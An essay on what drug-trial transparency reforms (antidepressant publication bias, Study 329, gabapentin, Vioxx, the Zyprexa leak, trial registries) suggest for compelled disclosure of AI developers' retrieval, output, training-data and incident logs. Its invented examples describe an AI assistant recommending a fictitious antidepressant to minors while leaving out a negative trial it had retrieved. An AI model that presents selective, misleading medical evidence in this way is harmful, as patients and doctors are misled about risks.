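# What drug-trial transparency reforms suggest about compelled disclosure of AI system logs

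## What drug companies kept private and what AI logs record

Compelled disclosure is the release of records because a law, a regulator or a court requires it. Drug companies have been subject to several forms of it for more than twenty years. The company legally responsible for a drug trial, called the sponsor, once decided alone which trials the public would hear about. Lawsuits, public registries, results-reporting laws and rights of access to regulators' files have each taken away part of that control. AI developers, the companies that train and offer AI models, now hold large private records too, and courts and legislatures have begun to ask for them. The drug reforms are a useful precedent, partly because researchers have measured what sponsors left out.

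### Trials the journals left out

In the best-known measurement, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles on antidepressants with the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) internal reviews of the same research. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug. It must also fix its methods of analysis in advance and report the results by those methods, including the raw data, so the FDA's files include the failed trials. For eight of the twelve drugs, the team got paper copies of the reviews from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records.

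The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Journals never published 23 of the trials (31 percent), which had enrolled 3,449 patients. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a way that conveyed a positive outcome, and 3 were published as not positive. A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 positive results out of 51 (94 percent), whereas the FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive (51 percent).

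A duty to publish alone would not have caught the 11 misleading articles. In each of those trials, the drug had missed its primary outcome, the measure the protocol had named in advance as the test of success. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and two gave more prominence to a more favorable one.

Selective publication also enlarged the apparent benefit. Benefit is usually measured by effect size (here Hedges's g), which is the difference between the average result on the drug and the average on placebo, divided by the pooled standard deviation. The effect size was 0.31 in the full FDA data and 0.41 in the journals, an inflation of 32 percent overall and 11 to 69 percent for individual drugs. The drugs did beat placebo, but doctors and patients lacked a fair estimate of how much, to weigh against side effects and cost. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors and authors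 had failed to submit the bad results or editors had rejected them. The answer matters for blame but less for law, since a sponsor with a duty to post results must do so whatever an editor decides.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that reporting had improved when it repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all of them faithfully. Journals also faithfully reported seven of the other 15, or 47 percent, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. (The 11 percent is 4 of 37 trials in the 2022 paper, while the original paper counted 3 of 36.) The remaining eight trials all tested vilazodone or desvenlafaxine. Six of them were never published, and two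 appeared only in a pooled analysis with a positive headline. The inflation of effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, although that restriction favours the trials that went well.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from compulsion. Between the older drugs and the newer ones, journal editors began requiring trial registration, and Congress passed a 2007 law on registering trials and reporting results. Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to give such changes a major role, but add that the lawsuits and publicity around antidepressants might have brought much of the improvement anyway. A before-and-after comparison of sixteen drugs cannot separate the effects of the new rules from those of the lawsuits and publicity.

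### Four layers of a trial record

Each trial in the FDA's files has a much larger body of records behind it. The Institute of Medicine's *Discussion Framework for Clinical Trial Data Sharing* (2014), from a US advisory body, describes these records. Four layers of them matter for disclosure.

| Layer | What it contains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The plan: who may take part, which outcomes count, how staff will measure and analyse them | Sponsor, trial sites, ethics boards; the FDA for trials that support an application; the public sees the main points in a registry |
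| Summary results | Tables of the major outcomes and adverse events | Anyone, once the sponsor posts them in a registry |
| Clinical study report | The full account of one trial, often thousands of pages with appendices | Sponsor and the regulators to which it applied |
| Individual participant data | Each patient's measurements, from raw forms to a cleaned dataset | Trial sites, contractors, sponsor; regulators that require it; sometimes approved researchers |

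Zarin and Tse (2016), in *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, describe trial reporting as a pyramid, with registration at the base, summary results in the middle and participant data at the top. Their test case is Study 329, a trial of paroxetine (Paxil) in depressed adolescents by SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline. The 2001 journal article implied that the drug was safe and effective. Other researchers later obtained the original case report forms, on which trial staff record each patient's details, for about a third of the 275 participants. They concluded that the trial had not shown that the drug was safe or effective. They also found that some signs of suicidality had been recorded under milder headings such as "mood lability".

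Zarin and Tse argue that registration and posted summary results would have dealt with most of the trouble without giving outsiders the raw forms. They worked at ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, and so had some stake in the answer. Registration would have revealed that other paroxetine trials in children existed and let readers spot unplanned outcomes. Posted summary results would have included every planned outcome and all serious adverse events. Only the mislabelled events required the forms themselves. The data-sharing schemes common at the time would not have exposed these events, because they released coded datasets, in which the events were already mislabelled, and only after a journal had published the trial.

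### Logs that AI developers keep

A drug trial has a plan, a start and an end, and the sponsor knows the date of each. AI records are less orderly. Suppose an AI assistant overstates the benefits of tarvoxine, a fictitious antidepressant, to people who ask about treating teenagers. The explanation would be spread across four different logs.

The retrieval log is the record of which documents the system searched for, fetched and used in an answer. Many assistants first search the web or a company's files and then pass extracts to the model. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the record should identify the extracts, their source documents, their similarity scores (how closely each matched the question) and the access filter in force. To explain the answer, one also needs the prompt, the template around it and the model's configuration. The design in *Towards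 a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), for a system that searches scientific papers, adds the version of the index, the caller, the time, and the evidence that the system retrieved and then ignored. An invented entry:

The log shows that at 09:12:44 UTC on 14 October 2026, business account 4471 asked whether tarvoxine helps depressed teenagers. The system rewrote the question as "tarvoxine adolescent depression trial results" and searched version 88 of its index. It opened the manufacturer's product page, a 2024 magazine article, and the results section of a trial registry record. Its answer cited the product page and the article but not the registry record.

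Software records this information automatically at every request. The person who asked sees two links, but the business that runs the assistant can look up more. In the web search tool that OpenAI offers to programmers, the basic record covers the queries, the pages opened and the searches within a page. A separate field returns every address consulted, which is often a longer list than the citations. The difference between the sources consulted and those cited resembles, on a smaller scale, the gap between what the FDA had on file and what journals published.

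Retrieval logs can be deleted or altered before a court or regulator sees them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reports that OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days by default, and Google's cloud service keeps its equivalent logs for 90. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps neither prompts nor replies from eligible business customers once it has processed a request, so a court or regulator would have to look for a copy on the customer's side. Ansari also rates today's retrieval logging as not tamper-evident, meaning that someone could alter an entry undetected. Where a log stores only a web address, the page may have changed by the time anyone checks it.

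The output log, which is separate from the retrieval log, stores prompts and replies. News publishers and OpenAI have fought over it in court. It also has its own retention schedule. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays until the user or a workspace policy deletes it, and permanent deletion normally follows within 30 days unless the company must keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons.

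The training-data record belongs to an earlier stage. It shows which datasets a model was trained on, where they came from and how staff processed them. Medicine supplies one of the more demanding designs: *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) treats the documentation as a set of versioned fields that a computer can check, each tied to a particular event in the history of the data. The complaint behind it is that reviewers of clinical language models often cannot verify basic claims, for instance that no patient's notes appear in both the training set and the test set. An invented entry:

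> Version 3 of dataset HF-07 contains 1.9 million public posts from a patients' forum, crawled from 2 to 9 March 2025. No licence is on file. Processing removed duplicates, usernames and posts shorter than 20 words. The dataset's fingerprint is 9c1e…07. It was used in the main training run of model M, from 1 June 2025.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone edits the file. An outsider can use it to confirm that the dataset a developer hands over is the one the developer logged, but it cannot restore a deleted dataset. Data engineers or their software write this record, and as a rule only people inside the company read it. The main danger is that nobody writes it. Once staff have merged several collections and removed the duplicates, it may be impossible to trace where a given post came from.

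Judgement enters most with the incident log, a developer's internal record of harmful or unintended model behaviour and of the response to it. An entry exists only because an employee decided that something had gone wrong. An invented one:

> Incident 212, opened 3 November 2026. Model M, fourth release. Source: clinic complaint. Behaviour: assistant recommended tarvoxine for patients under 18 in 37 of 50 repeat tests, without mentioning the negative trial. Category: factual error. Severity: 2 of 5. Action: changed search ranking, 6 November. External notice: none. Closed 7 November.

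An employee filed the event as a "factual error". Another might have filed it as a danger to minors, and the choice of label could determine whether any duty to report applied. As with "mood lability", the remedy would be for someone to see the underlying material, in this case the conversations. But conversations expire, and a 30-day schedule would already have erased the 14 October exchange if the clinic had complained on 20 November.

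Developers differ on how much of that material to keep. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had required 30-day data retention for business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a system that would send the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI accepts that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. If its system works as described, an incident entry could be based on an alert, with no stored conversation to check it against. That would protect the customer's privacy but make the company's account harder to verify later.

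### Who receives the records

The Institute of Medicine listed possible recipients of trial data, from the patients themselves to competitors, journalists and lawyers preparing a suit. Most recipients of compelled disclosures fall into four groups, which receive very different material.

Public release lets anyone check the data for any purpose. It also exposes patients' information and trade secrets the most, so the public tends to get the least detail.

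A regulator can demand far more, but the antidepressant case shows the risk of disclosing records only to the regulator. The FDA had records of all 74 trials and had judged about half of them unsuccessful, while the journals doctors read reported nearly every trial as a success. Private files can still help a regulator enforce public reporting. In *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), most of them at the FDA, explain that the agency consults unpublished protocols and study reports when deciding whether a trial falls under the reporting law.

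Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can be ordered to give the other relevant documents. It can produce records that no registry would hold, but only if they bear on the dispute, and a protective order often limits who may read them.

Approved researchers work under controlled access. They typically sign an agreement that may forbid them to identify participants or pass the data on, and may require them to tell the sponsor about any safety concern they find. In some schemes, the data holder runs the analysis and sends them only the result.

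Each drug-trial disclosure mechanism has requirements that determine which AI logs it could cover. A registry needs an event that a company can announce before it knows the outcome. A training run might qualify, but a single web search, one of millions, does not. A law requiring companies to report results needs a definition of a result and an agency willing to penalize companies that don't report. Access to a regulator's files works only if the regulator holds the relevant files. A court order needs a plaintiff and a log that the developer has not yet deleted.

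## What lawsuits forced drug companies to hand over

Lawsuits have revealed facts about drug trials that no journal or registry would have published, such as who really wrote an article and why a company withheld a result. Most of these facts emerged through discovery, which American courts allow more broadly than courts in most other countries, and the best-known cases are American.

### From complaint to unsealing

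Suppose the parents of a teenager who fell ill while taking tarvoxine sue its manufacturer in a US federal court. Their complaint sets out the facts they allege and the laws they think the company broke. The company will usually ask the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge agrees, the suit generally ends before the company has handed over any records. The company must preserve records as soon as it can reasonably expect a suit, but this duty does not restore anything it had already deleted.

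If the court doesn't dismiss the complaint, the parents' lawyers send a request for production, which might cover every protocol, amendment and final report for trials of tarvoxine in patients under 18, and every email about whether to publish them. Under the federal rules, they can ask for anything that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, except privileged material such as legal advice. They can also subpoena outsiders, such as the contractor that ran the trial or the firm that drafted the article.

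The company has 30 days to answer, and it normally objects. It may argue that the request is too broad, that the search would cost too much or that some of the emails are privileged. The two sides then negotiate whose mailboxes to search, which search terms to use and which years to cover. If they can't agree, the parents can ask the judge to compel production, and the judge may order all, some or none of it.

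Before it hands over any documents, the company will want a protective order, which a judge can grant for "good cause", including the protection of trade secrets. In large drug cases the two sides usually agree on a blanket order. The company stamps pages as confidential, and only the lawyers, their experts and the court may read them. No judge checks each stamp. The parents' lawyers could challenge one, but they have little reason to spend time on it because they can already read the page. In a June 2004 news report carried by Healthy Skepticism, a group that campaigns against misleading drug promotion, a critic of the antidepressant makers complains that confidentiality orders still forbade the release of company documents.

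Companies can have to produce millions of pages, and lawyers question employees about them under oath. The public doesn't see documents that the two sides only exchange, because they are not court records. Once a lawyer attaches a document to an important motion or shows it to a jury, the public has a presumptive right to see it unless the company persuades the judge to seal it. Newspapers and researchers can also ask a judge to unseal documents. Documents therefore tend to become public when there is a contested motion or a trial, and usually stay private when the case settles early.

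### New York's suit over Paxil

The most influential of the drug suits ended soon after it was filed. On 2 June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) over paroxetine (Paxil). The FDA had approved the drug only for adults, but American doctors may prescribe approved drugs for other uses, which is called off-label prescribing. According to the New York Attorney General's *Complaint*, American doctors wrote about 2.1 million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002. Nearly 900,000 were for patients whose main diagnosis was a mood disorder, and those prescriptions earned GSK about $55 million.

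GSK had run three placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine in young people with depression. In Study 377, the drug did no better than placebo on any measure. In Study 701, the placebo group did better on the primary measure. In Study 329, the drug showed no advantage on either primary measure but did on some others. Across the three trials, behaviour that might be related to suicide was about twice as common on paroxetine as on placebo. GSK published only Study 329.

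The state's most damaging evidence was an internal company document from 1998, which had become public that February at an FDA hearing on antidepressants and suicidality in minors. It set a target to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" and so "minimise any potential negative commercial impact", and it recommended a full article on Study 329, the only trial with some favourable findings. When the article appeared, a product manager sent it to the sales force with a note that Paxil had shown "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescents. Staff also sent letters to doctors who asked about treating young people. The letters of November 2001 and January 2003 left out Study 701. One of them gave a figure for possibly suicidal behaviour in the paroxetine group but no placebo figure for comparison.

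New York sued GSK under Executive Law 63(12) because no law imposed a duty to publish. This consumer-fraud statute lets the attorney general act against repeated deception in business, including the "concealment" or "suppression" of a material fact. The state argued that doctors owe their patients an independent judgment of risks and benefits, and that GSK deceived doctors by giving them the favourable evidence and withholding the rest, whether or not they would have prescribed the drug anyway. The state therefore did not have to prove that paroxetine had injured any particular child. California Healthline's *New York Attorney General Files Suit Against GlaxoSmithKline* (2004) cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s view that this use of consumer-protection law against a large drug company was novel.

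GSK replied that it had hidden nothing. Its spokeswoman told CBS News that the data in dispute had already come out by other means and that the company had put the negative results on its website that June. This defence had some merit, since the state itself acknowledged that GSK had presented information from Study 377 at a medical convention in 1999 and had given regulators the reports on all three trials in 2002. But a convention talk reaches few of the family doctors and paediatricians who wrote many of the prescriptions. GSK also told different countries different things. In a British press release in June 2003, it mentioned a difference between drug and placebo in suicidal thinking or attempts, particularly among adolescents. Nine days later, in an American press release, it said that there was no evidence of such a risk in adults and that nobody in the paediatric trials had committed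 suicide.

The two sides settled on 26 August 2004, after twelve weeks, so no court ever ruled on the fraud theory. GSK paid $2.5 million, a small sum beside the $55 million in sales. The more important term was a public register of trial results, which Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure* (2004) describes in detail:

- By the end of 2005 GSK had to post summaries of all studies completed since 27 December 2000, the date of the merger that formed the company. It also had to post older ones that were likely to matter to a doctor's judgment.
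- For studies of drugs already on the market, the deadline was ten months after completion, or eight months where no journal had accepted an article or where the journal did not mind the posting. Summaries for newly approved drugs were due within ten months of first sale.
- A study counted as complete on the date of the last observation of the last patient, or of the last observation after a decision to stop early.
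- GSK had to advertise the register in seven prominent journals, on at least half a page, ahead of the first article.

The definition of completion matters because a company that could choose its own end date could put off its deadline. The order also had weaknesses. Confidentiality agreements with partners could delay a posting, GSK wrote its own summaries, and the terms bound no other company. Even so, the order created a standing duty to disclose future results, good and bad, to everyone, which discovery alone rarely does. Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) used the register in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, which pools results from the company's published and unpublished trials. Earlier reviewers had been limited to the trials submitted for a drug's first approval. Soon after the order, journal editors and Congress pushed the rest of the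 industry towards registration.

The legal theory may fit AI developers better than the register does. It requires a public claim and an internal record that contradicts it. An incident log could be that record if a developer had advertised a model as safe for teenagers while its staff were filing reports that it was not. The theory would be much less useful for a retrieval log, because a company rarely makes public claims about a single search.

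### Study 329, counted three times

Researchers have examined Study 329 more closely than almost any other trial because outsiders eventually saw the company's report and the patients' forms as well as the published article. The trial assigned 275 adolescents at 12 North American centres to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or placebo. The psychiatrist Martin Keller was first author of the favourable 2001 article in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, documents obtained through discovery in a lawsuit showed that a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft from a summary of the final study report, with limited input from the named authors. The article thanked her for "editorial assistance".

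The numbers instead came out after a group of researchers asked drug companies in 2013 to correct misreported trials and publish abandoned ones, and offered to do it themselves if the companies refused. GSK would not correct Study 329, maintaining that the article reflected its authors' honestly held views. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) therefore reanalysed the trial using the methods in its original protocol.

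The protocol named two primary outcomes. The first was the change in score on the Hamilton scale, a 52-point measure of depression, on which the trial's designers had decided that a difference of 4 points would matter to patients. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a gap of 1.6 points that could easily have arisen by chance (P=0.20 across the three groups). The second was the share of patients who responded to treatment, which was 67 percent on paroxetine and 55 percent on placebo. That difference was not statistically significant either. The article's positive findings rested on four other measures, none of which appeared in the protocol or its amendments. According to the company's report, they came from an analysis plan written about two months before staff learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan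 and never received it.

The harms changed with each layer of the record.

| Source | Adverse events, paroxetine (93 patients) | Adverse events, placebo (87 patients) | Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, paroxetine | Same, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 265 | 207 | 5 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 338 | 277 | 7 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 481 | 330 | 11 | 2 |

Part of the growth comes from choices that reasonable people could make differently. The article listed only events that affected at least 5 percent of patients. The reanalysis added events from the weeks when patients were tapering off the drug. It also used the standard medical dictionary instead of the company's own coding system, which had produced the mild labels for suicidal behaviour. Le Noury and colleagues concede that other coders might classify a few of the suicidal cases differently. Their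 conclusion that the drug did not work does not depend on these choices, and their efficacy figures matched the company's own. SmithKline Beecham's *A Multi-center, Double-blind, Placebo Controlled Study of Paroxetine and Imipramine in Adolescents* (1998), the final report on the trial, predates the article by more than two years.

That report was on GSK's website by the time of the reanalysis. The team had to negotiate for access to the patients' forms, about 77,000 pages, and GSK let them read the forms only through a remote desktop. The system was so slow that one person did the reading. She read 93 of the 275 forms, and the team found 23 adverse events on paroxetine that the company's listings had missed. At least 1,000 pages were missing, and the team could see no pattern in the gaps. Such controlled access satisfies a formal demand for disclosure but leaves most of the record unread.

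The reanalysis may be biased too. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that one of them, David Healy, had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and that a law firm had paid another, Jon Jureidini, to analyse the company's documents in a class action. They partly address this concern by publishing their data and code, so that sceptics can redo the count.

Correction has been slow. In 2012 the US Department of Justice alleged that GSK had taken part in preparing, publishing and distributing a misleading article about Study 329. GSK agreed that year to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges over several drugs. The journal left the article unmarked until 2025, when it published an expression of concern shortly after a lawyer seeking a retraction sued its owner and publisher. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial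 Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In March 2026 a judge dismissed the case because the lawyer had not plausibly alleged that a journal article is a consumer good or service under the local law, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The journal was still conducting its own review at that point.

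### Gabapentin: the plan against the article

In the gabapentin litigation, discovery produced the trial records themselves. The FDA approved the drug, sold as Neurontin, for epilepsy in December 1993, and its makers also promoted it for many other uses. A former employee, David Franklin, filed a whistleblower suit. The Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004) announced that the manufacturer would plead guilty and pay more than $430 million over illegal off-label promotion. Pfizer had bought the company by then, and the health insurer Kaiser sued Pfizer in Boston to recover what Kaiser had spent on the drug.

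Kaiser's lawyers hired Kay Dickersin, a specialist in how researchers report trials, as an expert witness. Vedula, Bero, Dickersin and colleagues based *Outcome Reporting in Industry-Sponsored Trials of Gabapentin for Off-Label Use* (2009) on the protocols and internal research reports that Dickersin received. The paper compares the primary outcome in each protocol with the one in the published article, for trials in migraine, bipolar disorder and two kinds of pain.

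Internal documents were available for 20 trials, 12 of which had been published. In 8 of the 12, the primary outcome in the article differed from the one in the protocol. The protocols of the published trials named 21 primary outcomes, but the articles omitted 6 of these and reported 4 as secondary outcomes. The articles presented 28 primary outcomes, of which 12 were new. When the planned outcome showed no significant benefit, the company either did not report the trial in full or reported it with a different primary outcome.

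A switch like this is hard to see from the article alone because the article looks complete. The switch also had commercial value. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (2012) explains that a company could lawfully give doctors peer-reviewed articles about unapproved uses, provided the articles were not false or misleading, and that no rule required it to publish failed trials.

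Pfizer told ABC News, in *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated* (2009), that it had not tried to mislead doctors, and pointed out that the paper grew out of a report written for litigation. Some of the scientists who ran the trials also objected. In *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin* (2010), Gordh, Jensen and Kalso strongly disagreed with how the paper treated their trial of pain after nerve injury. The litigation link is a fair reason for caution about which trials the lawyers supplied and about the paper's judgment calls. It is a weaker objection to the comparison itself, because Pfizer held both of the documents being compared and could have rebutted the comparison trial by trial.

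### Rofecoxib: what the regulator had not seen

Merck withdrew rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, in September 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Tens of thousands of people sued. In April 2008 *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, published two papers that drew on documents from those suits.

*Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) examined two trials in which Merck had tested whether rofecoxib could treat or prevent dementia. The published articles described the drug as well tolerated and included no statistical tests of the deaths. But in April 2001, Merck's own staff had pooled the two trials and counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on placebo, roughly a threefold risk. They had analyzed the deaths by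 intention to treat, which counts patients in the group the trial assigned them to even after they stop taking the pills.

In July 2001 Merck sent the FDA a safety report that counted only deaths during treatment or soon after it, 29 on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo. Merck did not give the FDA the intention-to-treat analysis at the time. One of the trials was still running, so the two analyses do not cover the same period. The antidepressant comparison described earlier worked because the FDA's files were complete. Its rofecoxib file was incomplete, and the rest came out only because a court could compel Merck to hand over internal records.

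The other paper, *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (Ross, Hill and colleagues, 2008), examined authorship using about 250 relevant documents. For trials, Merck employees or hired medical writers often prepared the manuscript, and the company then recruited academics, whom it frequently listed as first or second author. For review articles, its marketing staff planned the paper, paid a firm to write it and offered an academic a fee to sign. Of 24 articles on trials, 22 disclosed Merck's funding, but only 36 of 72 review articles disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author. Merck disputed both papers, and Ross and colleagues had been paid consultants to people suing the company. No registry would have recorded these authorship arrangements, since they were made in emails and contracts.

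### The Zyprexa leak

The documents in these cases became public through a court decision, a settlement or a trial. Documents about olanzapine, the antipsychotic that Eli Lilly sells as Zyprexa, came out instead because someone circumvented the protective order.

Patients had sued Lilly over weight gain and diabetes, and a federal court in Brooklyn had placed the company's documents under a blanket order. David Egilman, an expert for the plaintiffs who also worked on the rofecoxib authorship paper, held copies. The order required any expert who received a subpoena for the documents from another case to tell Lilly and give it a reasonable chance to object. In December 2006 James Gottstein, an Alaskan lawyer who campaigned against forced psychiatric medication, subpoenaed Egilman in an unrelated Alaskan case. Egilman notified Lilly. Gottstein then issued a second subpoena without Lilly's knowledge.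 It set an earlier deadline, and Egilman began sending him the files.

Gottstein passed copies to several people, including Alex Berenson of the *New York Times*. Berenson's articles that month reported that Lilly had played down the drug's links to obesity and high blood sugar and had encouraged doctors to prescribe it to older people with dementia, a use the FDA had not approved. Lilly replied that the documents gave a misleading picture.

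In February 2007 Judge Jack Weinstein found that Egilman, Gottstein and Berenson had worked together to evade the order. He required Gottstein and others to return the documents and barred them from sharing the material further. He did not extend the injunction to websites that had posted copies, since he doubted that a court could enforce it against them. Egilman later paid Lilly $100,000, and a federal appeals court upheld the injunction against Gottstein in 2010. By then Weinstein had already unsealed many of the documents, in 2008, and Lilly had agreed in January 2009 to plead guilty to off-label promotion and pay about $1.4 billion.

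It is hard to say that the leak did harm, since the documents concerned the risks of a drug that many people were taking and a judge eventually unsealed them. But companies agree to produce millions of pages without fighting over each one largely because they trust protective orders. If experts could release whatever they thought the public should see, companies would contest every request. The same bargain would apply to an AI developer's output logs, except that many of the secrets in them belong to users.

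### An archive of what came out

Court files are scattered and hard to search, so released documents have little use unless someone collects them. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) does this in its Industry Documents Library, which grew out of a collection of tobacco company papers. In their 1998 settlement with US states, cigarette makers agreed to publish the documents they had produced in litigation, and the tobacco collection now holds millions of them.

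The Drug Industry Document Archive followed in 2005, starting with the Neurontin papers. According to a disclosure note in *Suicide-related behaviors in older patients with new anti-epileptic drug use*, a study of US veterans, the lead lawyer for the plaintiff in Franklin's suit provided the seed money. Michael Steinman, one of the archive's founding members, had been an unpaid expert witness on the same side. So the archive exists because of people who had sued the industry, and it holds what they could obtain and were free to release. That is no reason to doubt that a given memo is genuine, but nobody can estimate from the archive how common a practice was, because companies that avoided lawsuits or settled them quietly have left little trace in it.

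In 2021 UCSF and Johns Hopkins University opened a similar archive of documents from companies that made and sold opioids. Some of the opioid settlements required companies to hand over documents for publication.

### Late, partial and often sealed

Discovery usually comes years after the harm. Merck's staff counted the deaths in the dementia trials in April 2001, but doctors could not read the figures until April 2008, three and a half years after the drug had left the market. The public saw GSK's plan to manage its paediatric data about five years after it was written. The evidence survived in these cases because companies must keep trial records for years. An AI developer's retrieval logs would usually be gone before a complaint reached the court, but training-data records and incident logs are more likely to survive.

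Discovery also covers only the matters in dispute. Kaiser's case was about four unapproved uses of gabapentin, so the researchers could study only trials of those uses. *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents* (2013), a later paper by the same group, used documents that Dickersin received while preparing her report for the plaintiffs' lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers also look for documents that will help them win, so a memo that shows a company behaving well is less likely to reach a researcher. There is no discovery when nobody has standing to sue, as the lawyer who wanted the Study 329 article retracted found out at the first step.

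Settlement is the most common limit on what lawsuits make public. In 2005 Lilly agreed to pay about $690 million to settle some 8,000 Zyprexa claims, and its documents stayed under the protective order for another year and a half, until the leak. Everyone involved had a reason to accept this, since the company wanted secrecy, the patients wanted compensation without a long trial, and the lawyers had already read the documents. Doctors and the patients still taking the drug had the most to gain from publication, but they took no part in the negotiations. Florida and Texas restrict secrecy where it would conceal a danger to the public, but most American courts leave the matter largely to the parties and the judge. Publication is most likely when the plaintiff is a government that wants it as part of the settlement, as New York did with GSK and the states did with the cigarette makers.

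## Registering work before its results are known

A trial registry is a public database in which sponsors list their trials at the start, before anyone knows which will succeed. Each entry names the outcomes the sponsor intends to measure, so anyone can later compare the registry with what journals publish. If the registry lists five trials of a drug and journals have published two, three are unpublished. If an article's main result is an outcome that the entry does not mention, someone changed the plan. Readers can notice either problem without a lawsuit, which would reveal a company's plans only years after the company had acted on them.

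The FDA had a list like this for the antidepressants but kept it in its own files. A public registry lets doctors, patients and rival researchers see the list. It is still a modest tool, because an entry contains no results until the sponsor adds them.

### One entry, field by field

The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, belongs to the US National Library of Medicine. Suppose the maker of tarvoxine, the fictitious antidepressant, wants to test it in teenagers. Its entry would include these fields:

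| Field | Invented entry | Use to a later reader |
|---|---|---|
| Registry number | A code beginning with NCT | Ties articles, talks and results tables to one trial |
| Responsible party | The manufacturer | Identifies who must answer for missing results |
| Intervention | Tarvoxine 20 mg a day, or placebo | Lets a search find every trial of the drug |
| Design | Random assignment, double-blind, 240 patients, eight weeks | Exposes a trial that stopped early |
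| Eligibility | Ages 12 to 17, depressed for at least eight weeks | Exposes an article that covers only some of the patients |
| Locations and status | 14 US sites, recruiting | Helps patients join; shows whether the trial is still running |
| Primary outcome | Change in Hamilton depression score at week 8 | Fixes the test of success |
| Secondary outcomes | Share of patients who respond; suicidal thoughts or acts up to week 12 | Fixes the other measures the sponsor owes readers |
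| Dates | Submitted 20 April 2026; first patient 4 May 2026; last primary measurement June 2027 | Shows whether registration came first |

The primary outcome entry needs to state both a measure and a time. An entry that said only "depression" would let the company choose among several scales and clinic visits after seeing the data. In 2005, some companies still filled in the intervention field with descriptions too vague to identify the drug, so a doctor could not have found those trials by searching for its name.

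Sponsors write the entries. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) explains that registry staff review the mandatory fields and that a public history keeps every earlier version. The tarvoxine company could replace the Hamilton score in July 2027, but the old entry would stay visible with its date, which is useful only if someone reads the history.

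### Why sponsors began to register

Congress acted first, passing a law on 21 November 1997 that led to a public registry of trials in serious or life-threatening diseases. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Between May and July 2004, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, the FDA found that the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, had registered 95 percent of the required trials it funded, while drug companies had registered 66 percent of theirs.

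That summer New York sued GlaxoSmithKline over Paxil, and in September Merck withdrew Vioxx. In October members of Congress introduced bills to require registration of all trials, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day, but none passed, according to the medical news service MDedge. Deborah Zarin, who ran the registry, says in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that the public did not understand the purpose of registries until the outcry over those two drugs. Even then, she says, the surge in registrations began only when the journal editors acted.

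The editors belonged to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose 11 member journals included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*. In September 2004 they announced that they would not consider a trial for publication unless its sponsor had registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule covered trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

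This rule captured failed trials as well as successful ones because it required registration before the results were known. A company would gladly have registered only its successes, but it couldn't tell in advance which trials those would be. To be able to publish a good result, it had to register the trial at the start, and the entry stayed in the registry if the drug failed. The editors had no legal power and could only refuse to publish articles that sponsors wanted published.

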